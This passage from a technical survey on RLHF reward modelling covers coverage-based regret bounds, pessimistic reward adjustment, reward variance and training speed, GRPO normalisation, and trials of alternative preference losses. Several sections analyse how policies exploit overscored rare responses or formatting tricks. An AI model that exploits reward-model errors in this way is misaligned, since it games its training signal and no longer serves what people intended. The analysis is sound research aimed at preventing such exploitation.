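Limiting the range of the scores gives protection when the penalty is strong. With scores between 0 and 1, training at β = 0.2 multiplies a response's probability by at most 148, so a one-in-a-million response stays below 0.015%. At β = 0.05 the limit is about 485 million, which offers no protection. If a reward model overscores every response that uses some formatting trick, the relevant q is the combined probability of all those responses.

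### Regret as error times coverage

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, give a bound that separates error from coverage. Let γ² be the mean squared error of the scores over the starting policy's responses, after subtracting each prompt's average error. For a policy that always returns the highest-scored response,

regret ≤ 2γ√(C − 1).

For a single prompt, C is 1/π₀(y) for the rarest response y that any candidate reward model could rank first. With several prompts, C is the average of these values. Lee and colleagues study models fitted to numerical ratings, but this bound depends only on the size of the error. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) derives a related bound for preference labels. The harm from reward errors is at most proportional to the square root of the product of a coverage coefficient and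 the excess preference loss. If the coefficient is 100 times larger, the excess loss must be 100 times lower to give the same guarantee.

A pessimistic policy can do better by lowering the scores of rare responses. Lee and colleagues subtract from each response's score the largest error it could have when the average error is γ, which is γ√(1/π₀(y) − 1). The policy then returns the response with the highest adjusted score. Its regret bound has the same form, but C now depends only on the best response, not the rarest.

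In the example with A, B and C, γ is 0.158. The adjustments are:

| Response | Score | Reduction | Adjusted score | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.16 | 0.84 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0.16 | −0.16 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 5.0 | −2.0 | −2 |

The pessimistic policy returns A and has no regret, while the ordinary policy returns C and has a regret of 3. The corresponding bounds are 0.32 and 10.

To use this method, a developer has to know both γ and the starting policy's probabilities. Estimating γ requires some knowledge of the true reward. Long responses are also a problem because a language model gives almost every one a tiny probability, including the best one. Useful guarantees for language models therefore require coverage of features that many responses share.

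### Maximum likelihood and pessimism

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. They construct a case in which fitting the weights by maximum likelihood, which means minimising cross-entropy, fails however many comparisons the developer collects. Four responses have two relevant features, with true weights of −1 and 0.1:

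| Response | First feature | Second feature | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.9 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |

Of the n comparisons, n − 1 are between responses 1 and 2, which differ only in the second feature. Only the remaining comparison, between responses 2 and 3, gives any information about the first feature. Annotators pick response 2 over response 3 with probability 27%. If they do, maximum likelihood gives the first feature a positive weight when n is large, and the policy returns response 1 or 2 instead of response 4 and loses at least 1.

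More comparisons between responses 1 and 2 improve the estimate for the second feature but not the first. Zhu and colleagues prove that expected regret stays above 0.1 for every n > 1. Held-out pairs from the same source would not reveal the problem, because almost all of them compare responses 1 and 2. A model trained with another proper loss would still learn from the same misleading label.

Their pessimistic method values each policy by the worst-case feature weights among those consistent with the data to a chosen confidence level. The reduction for response 4 shrinks as 1/√n, while the reductions for responses 1 and 2 stay roughly constant because the first feature still has only one label. Regret then falls as 1/√n, even though response 4 never appears in a comparison, because the data cover its only non-zero feature.

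Zhu and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on the pessimistic one by more than a constant factor in the worst case, so poor coverage limits every method, including those with a better loss. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) gives a similar lower bound for every estimator that uses only comparisons sampled from the starting policy. If the responses came from another language model, that model's coverage determines the bound instead.

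The guarantees for pessimism are weaker for neural networks. When the reward is not linear in its parameters, Zhu and colleagues' error bound contains a term that does not shrink to zero with more data. Their method may also be impossible to run directly on a neural network. They suggest that the usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy acts as an approximate form of pessimism, since it keeps the policy near responses that the data cover.

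This helps explain why Wu and colleagues could prove their result for KL-regularised training without pessimism. The failing policy in Zhu and colleagues' example has no KL penalty.

### Why training may miss a rare response

The table for responses A, B and C describes the exact solution of KL-regularised training, which real training only approaches. For a policy with a separate parameter for each response, and with exact gradients and no KL penalty, the parameter for response y changes at the rate

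π(y) · (r(y) − average score).

C has the highest score, but the policy rarely produces it, so at the start of training the parameter for A rises about 100 times as fast as the one for C.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* proves a general version of this. If two rewards differ only on responses that are sufficiently improbable at the start, training on either gives nearly the same policy for a limited time. The longer the training, the more improbable those responses must be, with the required initial probability shrinking exponentially. The theorem covers simplified policies and a single prompt. In a language model, raising the probability of one response can also raise the probability of similar ones, so an overscored response may become common sooner than in the theorem's setting.

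### Accurate scores that teach slowly

The same update rule explains how an accurate reward model can be ineffective for training a policy. If the policy's likely responses all have nearly equal scores, r(y) minus the average is close to zero for each of them, and the policy hardly changes.

Razin and colleagues measure how far apart the scores are with reward variance, the variance of scores across the current policy's responses to a prompt. It equals half the average squared score difference between two independently drawn responses. Accuracy does not depend on the size of these differences.

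Their main theorem concerns the time that policy-gradient training needs to raise the expected reward for a prompt by a fixed amount. That time is at least proportional to

(average reward variance)^(−1/3),

where the average is over training prompts and the variance is under the starting policy. A reward model with a thousandth of the variance therefore has a minimum training time ten times as long. The bound applies to the true reward as well as the learned score. The constant depends on the required gain, the KL penalty, the maximum response length and the architecture of the language model.

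The proof starts from an earlier result that the gradient of expected reward is small when reward variance is small. A small initial gradient does not rule out fast learning, because the gradient could grow rapidly after a few steps. Razin and colleagues show that the higher derivatives are also small, so the gradient stays small for some time.

The slowdown can be larger than the minimum the theorem guarantees. Suppose a policy produces A and B equally often, and A is better. One reward model scores A higher by 1 and another scores it higher by 0.01, so both are perfectly accurate. With exact gradients and no KL penalty, raising A's share to 90% takes 100 times as long under the second model. The second model's reward variance is 10,000 times smaller, and for that difference the theorem guarantees only a slowdown of at least about 22 times.

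Razin and colleagues prove that a policy trained with a perfectly accurate reward model can take arbitrarily longer to raise true reward than one trained with a reward model that orders almost every pair wrongly. The inaccurate model scores one good response much higher than everything else, so the policy moves quickly towards that response and the model's mistakes hardly matter at first. The proof assumes a policy with a separate parameter for every response, which is far simpler than a language model.

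The result does not extend to best-of-N selection, which involves no training to slow down. A perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal there.

### One reward model, two policies

Reward variance depends on which responses the policy produces, so the best reward model can differ between policies. Suppose a reward model gives one good response a score of 1 and every other response 0. A policy that produces the good response 20% of the time has a reward variance of 0.16. For a policy that produces it 0.01% of the time, the variance is 0.0001, and the theorem's minimum training time is about 12 times as long.

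A second reward model could single out another good response that only the second policy often produces. Each policy would then improve quickly under one reward model and slowly under the other. Razin and colleagues prove that this can happen even when all the starting policies have the same expected true reward.

Reward variance can also fall during training. In simulations for *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, the best response had a true reward of 1, a mediocre one had 0.8 and all the others had −1. When the mediocre response was much more common at the start, training on the true reward first moved the policy towards that response and then stalled. If a policy produces the mediocre response 99% of the time and the best one 1%, the reward variance is only 0.0004. Wrongly scoring the mediocre response at −1 avoided the delay.

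A similar effect occurred in a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that had to satisfy two constraints in each response. When one constraint was much easier to satisfy at the start, giving half the reward for each could lead the model to learn only the easy one. Rewarding only responses that satisfied both could teach it both.

### What happened in training runs

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained a Pythia language model with 2.8 billion parameters. They treated scores from ArmoRM, a strong reward model, as the true reward. They used 80% of the prompts in UltraFeedback, a public preference data set, to train five reward models. Each model was trained with a different share of prompts that had pairs of Pythia's own responses, and the rest had UltraFeedback's original pairs. A sixth reward model kept ArmoRM's ranking but reduced the gaps between scores. They put all the scores on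 a common scale before using them to train Pythia.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on Pythia's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% Pythia pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% Pythia pairs | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% Pythia pairs | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% Pythia pairs | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| No Pythia pairs | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
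| True ranking, reduced gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate model with reduced gaps raised true reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. One learned reward model did better than the true reward for the first couple of passes through the data. After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback's responses. Averaging variance with accuracy on both kinds of response raised the correlation to 0.94.

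These correlations come from only six reward models, one of which the researchers designed to be accurate and slow. As the researchers note, the negative correlation therefore does not mean that accuracy is generally harmful.

Another experiment used four public reward models to train several Pythia and Llama 3.2 language models. The reward model that produced the largest gain in true reward differed between language models. Training with the highest-variance reward model always produced the largest gain in the score being optimized, but that reward model was inaccurate, so true reward did not rise to match.

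### Normalising the scores

Normalisation cannot repair poor coverage, because it leaves an overscored response at the top.

Rescaling the scores appears better suited to fixing slow learning. In the example with score gaps of 1 and 0.01, multiplying the smaller gap by 100 removes the delay. But that example assumes exact gradients, whereas real training estimates them from a sample of responses, so multiplying the scores also multiplies the sampling noise. In preliminary experiments, Razin and colleagues found that rescaling did not change their results.

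Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training algorithm, samples several responses to each prompt, subtracts their average score from each score and divides by the standard deviation of the scores. Scores of 2.001, 2.000 and 1.999 therefore produce the same update as scores of 3, 2 and 1. This helps if the tiny differences reflect quality, but if they are noise, the policy learns from them as strongly as it would from real differences. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the minimum noise in GRPO's gradient estimate is inversely proportional to reward variance, other things being equal, so a prompt with a hundredth of the variance has a minimum 100 times as high.

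Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* when the division helps. They prove that, with right-or-wrong rewards, the objective curves less on prompts with low reward variance, so training can safely take larger steps there. On mathematics problems, normalising each prompt's rewards gave better results than no normalisation for models with 1.5 billion parameters, but they found no statistically clear difference at 7 billion. A program can check these answers exactly, so the experiments do not show what happens when small score differences come from a reward model's errors.

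*ReDit* (2025) adds random noise to rewards to increase their variance and reports faster learning. Independent noise that averages zero does not change any response's expected reward, so it does not change the exact gradient in Razin and colleagues' theorem. Any benefit must come from how the algorithm handles sampled rewards.

### Collecting fresh labels

Labeling the current policy's responses addresses coverage directly. In the example with A, B and C, training at β = 0.5 raises C's share from 0.1% to 8.8%. Among pairs of different responses from the new policy, 48% include C, compared with 0.4% before, so annotators would soon reveal that C is bad. But this works only after the policy starts producing C, and each later change in the policy can introduce other unlabeled responses.

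Zhu and colleagues suggest choosing comparisons whose feature differences are rare in the existing data. In their example with four responses, the next comparison to label should be between responses 2 and 3, not 1 and 2 again. This can correct how the preference model scores a feature before the policy exploits the error, provided the developer knows which features matter.

Labelling the policy's own responses can also speed up its learning. In Razin and colleagues' table, training the reward model on pairs of Pythia's responses instead of UltraFeedback's doubled the reward variance and raised accuracy on Pythia's responses from 58.7% to 66.0%. Accuracy on UltraFeedback's responses fell by 13 percentage points, so a standard benchmark might have favoured the reward model from which the policy learns more slowly. However, labels cannot create variance where the policy's responses are equally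 good.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) updates the reward model during training without new labels, which are expensive. The reward model has access to the policy's internal activations and trains on the highest- and lowest-scored responses to each prompt, with the highest-scored one treated as the winner. Late in training, it often gave nearly identical scores to all the responses in a group, so the method also includes a term that widens score gaps. The method raised win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, by 5.2% to 8.0% over the standard algorithm.

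However, the reward model supplies its own labels in this method. If C has the highest score, the update treats C as the winner and can strengthen the mistake. The activations may help the reward model generalise better, but they do not replace a human judgement of C.

### Training for longer

More training can compensate for low reward variance, though it may take impractically long. More training also makes poor coverage more dangerous, because the policy has longer to find responses that the reward model scores too highly. In Razin and colleagues' runs, training on the learned reward models that gave fast early gains levelled off sooner than training on the true reward, and in some runs the true reward could be falling by the end.

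Policies trained with the accurate reward models also typically reached a given true reward with a smaller KL divergence from the starting policy. A developer who limits KL divergence and can run more training steps may therefore do better with an accurate reward model, even if the policy improves slowly under it.

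## Should cross-entropy be replaced? Arguments and trials

Cross-entropy doesn't include N or β, although the harm from a scoring error depends on both. Some researchers see this as its main advantage, because one reward model can then be used with any N or β. Others want the loss to account for the decision the model will be used to make. Both sides have proofs, but under different assumptions about what the model can learn.

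### The case for separation

In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, Gans (2026) argues for separating prediction from decision. The developer trains a model to estimate probabilities with a strictly proper loss, and takes the severity of mistakes into account only when choosing what to do.

Suppose a filter does 1 unit of harm when it blocks a good response and 4 units when it lets a bad one through. If a response is bad with probability q, the expected harm is 1 − q from blocking it and 4q from letting it through, so the filter should block when q is above 0.2. A developer can train with ordinary cross-entropy and set the threshold at 0.2, or build the harms into training by giving labels for bad responses four times the weight, and set the threshold at 0.5. With the weighted labels, the best prediction is 4q/(4q + 1 − q), which passes 0.5 exactly when q passes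 0.2, so both methods block the same responses.

This equivalence breaks down when learning is costly. Let Q be the probability that a random response is bad, given everything the model has learned to distinguish. Gans models training as choosing the distribution of Q that minimises

E[H(Q)] + C(Q),

where H(q) is the expected loss of a perfect prediction and C is the cost of telling cases apart, which comes from limited data, limited capacity or regularisation. The more sharply H bends, the more training gains from telling cases apart. If weighting the labels makes H bend less, the model learns fewer distinctions and its predictions move towards the average.

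Suppose 15% of responses are bad, and ordinary training produces a model that gives half of the responses a 5% probability of being bad and the other half 25%. The filter blocks the second half, and its average decision loss is 0.475. Suppose weighted training instead produces a model that gives half of them 11% and the other half 19%. The filter then blocks nothing, and its average decision loss is 0.6. Moving the threshold to 15% would not bring the loss back down to 0.475, because the second model is worse at separating bad responses from good ones.

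Gans proves that, under some assumptions, ordinary training is at least as good for every decision. Each action's expected payoff is linear in q, and the decision maker picks the action with the highest expected payoff, so that highest payoff is convex in q. Spreading the predictions further around the same average therefore cannot lower the average payoff.

The argument extends to RLHF, which builds one set of priorities into the policy. Suppose response A scores 1 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, while B scores 0.6 and 1. With 90% of the weight on helpfulness, A's weighted score is 0.92 and B's is 0.64, and training with a weak KL penalty makes the policy produce almost only A. If the developer later puts 70% of the weight on safety, A's score falls to 0.44 and B's rises to 0.88. A developer who kept the starting policy and selected among its samples could switch to B immediately.

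Gans acknowledges that the theorem has a weakness, which is that it depends on the scale of the loss. In the filter example, weights of 1 and ¼ express the same costs as weights of 4 and 1. With the first pair, H bends less than under ordinary cross-entropy at every q, and the theorem applies. With the second pair, H bends more at every q, and the same reasoning implies that weighted training learns more.

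Scale also complicates the choice between proper losses. In their usual forms, cross-entropy bends more than the Brier score everywhere, so it ranks higher under Gans's theory. But multiplying the Brier score by more than 2 makes it bend more than cross-entropy near q = ½. Exponential loss and the loss exp(−Δ) − Δ bend at least as much as cross-entropy everywhere, so they would rank above it under the theory. The theory assumes the cost of learning is the same for every loss, so it doesn't account for how sensitive each loss is to mislabelled pairs.

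For preference data, the theorem is an argument against weights that depend on which response won. Pair weights that do not depend on the winner reduce the incentive to learn about some pairs but increase it for others. Gans's proof does not cover that case because it assumes that one of the two trained models is more informative overall.

### Efficiency when the model is correct

A stronger argument for cross-entropy is that it weights each label by its precision. A one-parameter model shows how much this is worth. Suppose one parameter θ determines every score difference, so that Δ = θx, where x is the difference between two responses in some feature. Take any proper loss with the logistic link, and any pair weights that ignore the winner. The slope of the loss is then the gap between prediction and label times a multiplier m, which is 1 for unweighted cross-entropy and can vary between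 pairs for other losses. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, the estimate of θ from n labels has a variance of about

E[m²vx²] / (n · (E[mvx²])²), where v = p(1 − p).

By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, (E[mvx²])² is at most E[m²vx²] · E[vx²]. The variance is therefore at least 1/(n · E[vx²]), and a loss reaches this minimum only if m is the same for every pair.

For example, let θ be the overall scale of the rewards, and let half the pairs have a true difference of 1 and half a difference of 4. The variance of the estimate of θ is 4.2/n for cross-entropy, 5.1/n for exponential loss, 6.3/n for exp(−Δ) − Δ and 8.1/n for the Brier score. The Brier score needs almost twice as many labels as cross-entropy for the same precision because it gives little weight to the one-sided pairs, which carry a good deal of information about scale.

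The same result holds for many parameters at once and carries over to policies. For small errors, regret is a quadratic function of the errors in the scores, so estimates with lower variance give lower expected regret. With a correct model and enough data on every parameter, unweighted cross-entropy therefore gives the lowest expected regret of all these losses, whatever the value of β. The ideal pair weights derived from regret would raise expected regret here, because they add sampling noise and have no lasting error to correct.

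This large-sample result is only a guide for reward models, because they are neural networks. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) proves that a network trained with the Bradley-Terry loss on fixed numerical summaries of the responses converges to the true reward differences if the true reward is smooth enough. The error bound contains 1/(p(1 − p)), so it is weakest for pairs on which nearly all annotators agree.

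### The case for decision-focused learning

If the model cannot fit everything, the loss determines where its remaining errors fall. Decision-focused learning trains a predictor on the quality of the decisions its predictions lead to. *Decision-Focused Learning* (Mandi, Kotary and colleagues, 2023) surveys the field, which grew out of problems such as route planning and power scheduling. The survey measures decision quality by regret.

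Perfect predictions would always give perfect decisions, but among imperfect predictions, those with lower error can lead to worse decisions. For example, suppose a model is used to choose the better of two items whose true values are 2.5 and 3. Predictions of 0.5 and 8 have a total squared error of 29 but lead to the right choice. Predictions of 2.8 and 2.7 have a total squared error of only 0.18 but lead to the wrong choice and a loss of 0.5.

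For example, suppose the reward model used for best-of-N can score a response only by its length, so that r = θ · length. Of four responses, A is short and excellent. Among the other three, longer responses are better.

| Response | Length (hundreds of words) | True reward | Share under the starting policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 4% |
| B | 4 | 1 | 32% |
| C | 3 | 0 | 32% |
| D | 2 | −1 | 32% |

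On pairs drawn from the starting policy, cross-entropy is lowest at about θ = 0.5. This orders 89% of the pairs of different responses correctly but puts A last. Any negative θ orders only 11% of them correctly but puts A first. The average true reward of the selected response is:

| N | Cross-entropy (θ = 0.5) | Negative θ | Correct ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.77 | −0.22 | 1.12 |
| 16 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.96 |
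| 64 | 1.00 | 2.71 | 2.85 |

With 64 samples, the reward model that gets 89% of pairs wrong is much better than the other, but with four samples it does worse than choosing at random, which gives 0.12. As Gans objects, a developer who trains for N = 64 gets a specialised tool. But neither value of θ gives a model that is more informative overall, so Gans's theorem cannot be used to compare them.

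Adding one more feature, such as whether the answer is correct, could let the model give A its own high score. Training with cross-entropy would then produce the correct ranking and the best results at every N.

### SPO+ and what it needs

Regret under best-of-N is hard to minimise directly. A small change in the scores usually leaves the selected response unchanged, so regret has a slope of zero almost everywhere and jumps where two scores cross. Mandi and colleagues describe several ways to handle this, including replacing regret with a smoother loss.

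The best-known replacement is SPO+, which Adam Elmachtoub and Paul Grigas devised. "SPO" stands for "smart predict, then optimise". For a policy that returns the highest-scored response to a prompt, it equals

max over y of [2r(y) − r*(y)] − 2r(y*) + r*(y*),

where y* is the response with the highest true reward. SPO+ is convex in the scores, so gradient methods can work with it, and it is never less than regret. To see this, put the response that the policy selects in place of y in the maximum. The result is regret plus twice the amount by which that response outscores y*, and this amount cannot be negative. SPO+ reaches zero once y* leads every other response by at least half its true lead.

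In the length example, SPO+ is 5 at θ = 0.5, where the regret of always returning the top response is 2. SPO+ falls to 0 once θ is −2 or lower. Minimizing it would therefore select the model that puts A first.

To compute SPO+, a developer needs to know which response is best and the true reward of every response that might reach the maximum. In the problems that Mandi and colleagues survey, each training example includes the true quantities, such as road travel times, but a preference label shows only which of two responses one annotator picked. Regret is smooth under KL-regularised training, so SPO+ isn't needed there, but that regret also depends on the true reward, r*.

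A developer could treat the winner of each pair as having reward 1 and the loser 0. SPO+ then becomes

max(0, 1 − 2Δ),

where Δ is the winner's score minus the loser's. This is a hinge loss, which stops penalising a pair once the winner leads by a fixed margin. Taken alone, a pair on which 51% of annotators prefer A and a pair on which 90% do both settle at Δ = ½. So the method meant to focus on decisions discards the sizes of the reward differences, which KL-regularised training uses.

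With more than two responses, minimising the hinge loss can even fail to recover their order. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer A to B, 55% prefer B to C, and 65% prefer A to C, in line with the Bradley-Terry model. If each pair is equally common, the scores that minimise the hinge loss put B and C level, one margin below A. Scoring B above C would put B less than a margin below A or C more than a margin below A, and either change would add more to the loss than the gap between B and C would remove.

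### Conditions for each

Separation works better when the model can represent the true reward and the data cover the responses that matter. It also suits a developer who will use the same scores with several values of N or β. Decision-focused learning works better when the model has lasting errors, the developer knows how the scores will be used, and numerical rewards are available for whole sets of responses. Programs can supply these rewards for mathematics and code, and gold models supply them in experiments.

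Gans also finds an exception to separation when people find probabilities too hard to use. In one study he cites, radiologists overrode confident AI predictions with less accurate judgements of their own, though the researchers had told them the predictions were well calibrated. A simpler output can then be better, even if it loses some information. This exception hardly affects best-of-N or KL-regularised training, where a program applies the scores.

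Ordinary preference training falls between these conditions, because even a large reward model gives each response a single score and is rarely trained on many labels for the best responses. Theory alone is therefore not enough to determine whether another loss would do better.

### Trials that measured accuracy

In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained a Gemma 2 model with 27 billion parameters on about 80,000 preference pairs, using eight losses. They compared the results on RewardBench, a benchmark that tests whether a reward model scores the better response in a pair higher. They did not compare policies trained with the reward models.

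In the table, σ is the logistic function, p = σ(Δ) is the probability the model gives to the observed winner, and m, T, γ and t are constants the developer chooses. The third column gives the score difference that minimises each loss on a single pair when 90% of annotators prefer one response. The values for the two focal losses use γ = 2.

| Loss | Formula | Best score difference | Recovers the probability? | RewardBench |
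|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | −log p | 2.2 | Yes | 93.8 |
| Cross-entropy with temperature | −log σ(Δ/T) | 2.2T | Yes, after dividing by T | 93.7 |
| Focal | −(1 − p)^γ log p | 0.8 | After a correction | 93.6 |
| Focal with penalty | −(1 − 2 max(p − ½, 0))^γ log p | 1.4 | After a correction | 93.4 |
| Hinge | max(0, m − Δ) | m | No | 93.3 |
| Tempered log (t < 0) | (1 − p^(1−t))/(1 − t) | No upper limit | No, only the order | 92.9 |
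| Margin squared error | (Δ − m)² | 0.8m | Yes, with a linear link | 92.3 |
| Separate classification | −log σ(r(winner)) − log(1 − σ(r(loser))) | 4.4 | No, learns win rates | 87.6 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss is the best overall, but the gaps among the top five are small. The temperature version gives a rough idea of how much of these gaps is due to chance. Its solutions differ from those of cross-entropy only in scale, yet it scored 1.5 points lower on chat questions and 0.7 points higher on safety. The 0.2-point difference between cross-entropy and focal loss is therefore weak evidence that either is better.

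Several of these losses would change a policy without changing the benchmark score. Focal loss gives less weight to pairs that the model already orders confidently. If 90% of annotators prefer A, a model trained with focal loss predicts a probability of only 69%, so KL-regularised training would move the policy less than intended at the same β. The version with a penalty discourages near-ties, so on an evenly split pair the model gives one of the responses, which could be either, a probability of 61%. RewardBench checks only which of two responses scores higher, so it cannot detect these distortions.

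The choice of data mattered more than the choice among the leading losses. With the Bradley-Terry loss, the same Gemma model scored 88.1 when trained on a mixture of about 700,000 pairs and 93.8 when trained on the 80,000 selected pairs. Liu and colleagues found that some training prompts overlapped with the benchmark, but removing them raised the score to 94.3.

Another kind of loss uses how strongly annotators prefer the winner. Meta trained the reward models for Llama 2, its 2023 language model, with

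−log σ(Δ − m),

where the margin m is larger when annotators report a stronger preference. The loss makes use of information that ordinary training throws away, but the scores no longer equal log-odds. With m fixed at 1, a pair on which 90% of annotators agree settles at Δ = 3.1, which the logistic function would read as 96%.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) replaces the single score with a distribution over ratings from 1 to 9. The language model reads a response, and its probabilities for the nine digits become the probabilities of the nine ratings. The predicted preference for A over B is the chance that a rating drawn for A exceeds one drawn for B:

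P(A beats B) = Σ_s P(A is rated s) · P(B is rated below s).

Training minimises the negative log of the probability assigned to the observed winner. A wide distribution can represent uncertainty, and one with two peaks can represent disagreement among annotators.

These distributions can fit preferences that no single set of scores can, including cyclic ones. But selection still requires one score per response, and the method uses the average rating, which can reverse a preference the model has learned. If B always gets 5, while A gets 9 with probability 40% and 4 otherwise, the model predicts that annotators prefer B 60% of the time. Best-of-N would still return A, because its average rating is 6.

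With a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, replacing the new loss with the Bradley-Terry loss lowered accuracy by 1.1 to 2.1 points across the benchmarks. Another experiment used role-playing prompts with 5 to 10 responses each and measured selection directly, by how often the top-scored response was one that annotators had labelled good. The best version was also trained on labels of each response as good, normal or bad.

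| Training method | Pairs ordered correctly | Top response was good |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 73.8% | 51.2% |
| Bradley-Terry with margin | 75.3% | 53.4% |
| Ordinal ratings | 74.4% | 54.1% |
| Ordinal ratings with quality labels | 75.8% | 55.8% |

The margin loss ordered more pairs correctly than plain ordinal ratings did, but selected good responses slightly less often. The loss alone may not explain the result in the last row, because the quality labels add information. The paper's main text reports no experiments that train a language model on the new scores, only ones that use them for selection.

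*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* also gives a reason for caution about rankings based on RewardBench, since a loss that does best there may not do best on other benchmarks. The paper reports that the 27-billion-parameter Skywork model scores 93.8 on RewardBench but 56.6 on each of two other preference benchmarks and 60.2 on a third.

### A trial with best-of-500

Sun and colleagues tested reward models by the responses the models selected. They argue that a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly, which is true for best-of-N but not for KL-regularised training. Their alternative to the Bradley-Terry loss is the separate classification in the table above. The model learns to label each response as a winner or a loser without seeing the other response in the pair, and the log-odds of winning become the response's score.

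The study included more than 12,000 experiments with six language models and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness prompts. Gold reward models supplied the labels and scored the response that each trained reward model ranked highest among 500 samples. To imitate human error, the researchers made labeling mistakes more likely when two responses had similar gold scores, with overall error rates between 5% and 38%.

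Classification generally selected better responses than the Bradley-Terry loss, and its advantage grew with the share of wrong labels. The Bradley-Terry loss did better when fewer than about 10% of the labels were wrong. Human preference data probably have a higher error rate than that, given how often annotators disagree.

The efficiency argument does not easily explain this result. In the experiments that varied the amount of data, the simulated annotators followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly, yet classification did better at every size from 5,000 to 40,000 labels. The efficiency guarantee applies to large samples and correct models, and small networks that take fixed summaries of the text as input may meet neither condition.

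It also contradicts Liu and colleagues' comparison, where separate classification came last by almost five points. One possible reason is that a response's win rate depends on which opponents annotators compared it with. Suppose two excellent responses meet only each other and each wins half the time, while a mediocre response meets only poor ones and wins 90% of the time. Classification gives the excellent responses a score of 0 and the mediocre one 2.2. These data contain no direct comparison between the two groups, but the Bradley-Terry loss at least does not train the model to rank them in the wrong order. Sun and colleagues drew both responses in each pair from the same language model, which makes opponents comparable, whereas Liu and colleagues combined data sets with responses from many models.

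Comparing responses to different prompts also gave better reward models than comparing responses to the same prompt, whichever loss was used. The improvement was greater when responses to the same prompt were similar in quality. Larger differences in quality led to fewer labelling errors.

### Trials that trained a policy

Noisy labels are also the reason for symmetric losses, which Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, tested on trained language models. A loss ℓ is symmetric if ℓ(Δ) + ℓ(−Δ) equals a constant K. One example is the sigmoid loss, 1 − p. If annotators flip a share ε of the labels at random, the expected loss on a pair becomes

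(1 − ε) ℓ(Δ) + ε ℓ(−Δ) = (1 − 2ε) ℓ(Δ) + εK.

When ε is below one half, the flips rescale the loss and add a constant, so the best reward model stays the same. With cross-entropy, flips can change the best reward model. If 99% of annotators prefer A and 20% of labels are flipped, only 79% of labels favour A, and the score difference that minimises cross-entropy falls from 4.6 to 1.35. Large differences shrink more than small ones, so a single set of scores may no longer fit all the pairs.

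A drawback of symmetric losses is that they also treat minority opinions as noise. The sigmoid loss, for example, is the absolute error of the predicted probability, so minimizing it pushes Δ upwards without limit whenever more than half of annotators prefer A.

Nishimori and colleagues prove that KL-regularised training improves on the starting policy's true reward if the scores are in the right order, and that minimising a broad class of losses gives that order. The second proof treats each pair separately, so it needs one set of scores that achieves the lowest possible loss on every pair at once. The sigmoid loss allows this because scores spaced far enough apart come close to the minimum on all pairs together, but the hinge loss does not, as the tie between B and C showed.

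A guarantee that true reward will improve is also weak, because regret can still rise. Suppose the starting policy produces A and B equally often, 55% of annotators prefer A, and β = 1. If the score difference grows without limit, the policy always returns A. True reward rises by 0.10, but the KL penalty is 0.69. Regret, which includes the penalty, rises from 0.005 under the starting policy to 0.60.

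In practice, training stops long before scores become infinite. Nishimori and colleagues replaced cross-entropy in DPO with symmetric losses and trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model for one pass through 20,000 pairs. They flipped up to 40% of the labels and had GPT-4o mini compare the model's responses with reference responses. They also tested ROPO, an earlier method for noisy labels, but used only its loss, which mixes cross-entropy and sigmoid loss.

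| Loss in DPO | Anthropic data, no added flips | Anthropic data, 40% flipped | UltraFeedback, no added flips | UltraFeedback, 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 84.5% | 79.6% | 60.3% | 55.5% |
| ROPO's mixture | 86.3% | 81.2% | 62.9% | 58.4% |
| Sigmoid | 85.8% | 82.1% | 63.3% | 60.7% |

The sigmoid loss beat cross-entropy in all four cases, including by 3 points on UltraFeedback without added flips. This is the clearest evidence among these trials that another loss can produce a better policy. The researchers generated responses ten times, which measures variation from sampling but not from training. The added flips were random, whereas real mistakes are more common when two responses are similar. Because DPO trains the policy directly, the experiment does not show how a separate reward model trained with these losses would behave under best-of-N or reinforcement learning.

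Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, keep cross-entropy and add a term that depends on the policy. After ordinary training, they adjust the reward model to minimise

(average score of the responses that best-of-n selects − average score of reference responses) + λ · cross-entropy,

where λ sets the importance of fitting the labels. The first part lowers the scores of whatever the reward model currently ranks highest. If the labels support a high score, lowering it raises cross-entropy, and the two terms balance. If a response has a high score only because no labelled pair resembles it, lowering the score costs nothing. In the earlier example of a rare bad response C that no comparison includes, the adjustment would push C down until the policy stopped selecting it. The resulting scores are deliberately biased and do not recover the annotators'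 probabilities.

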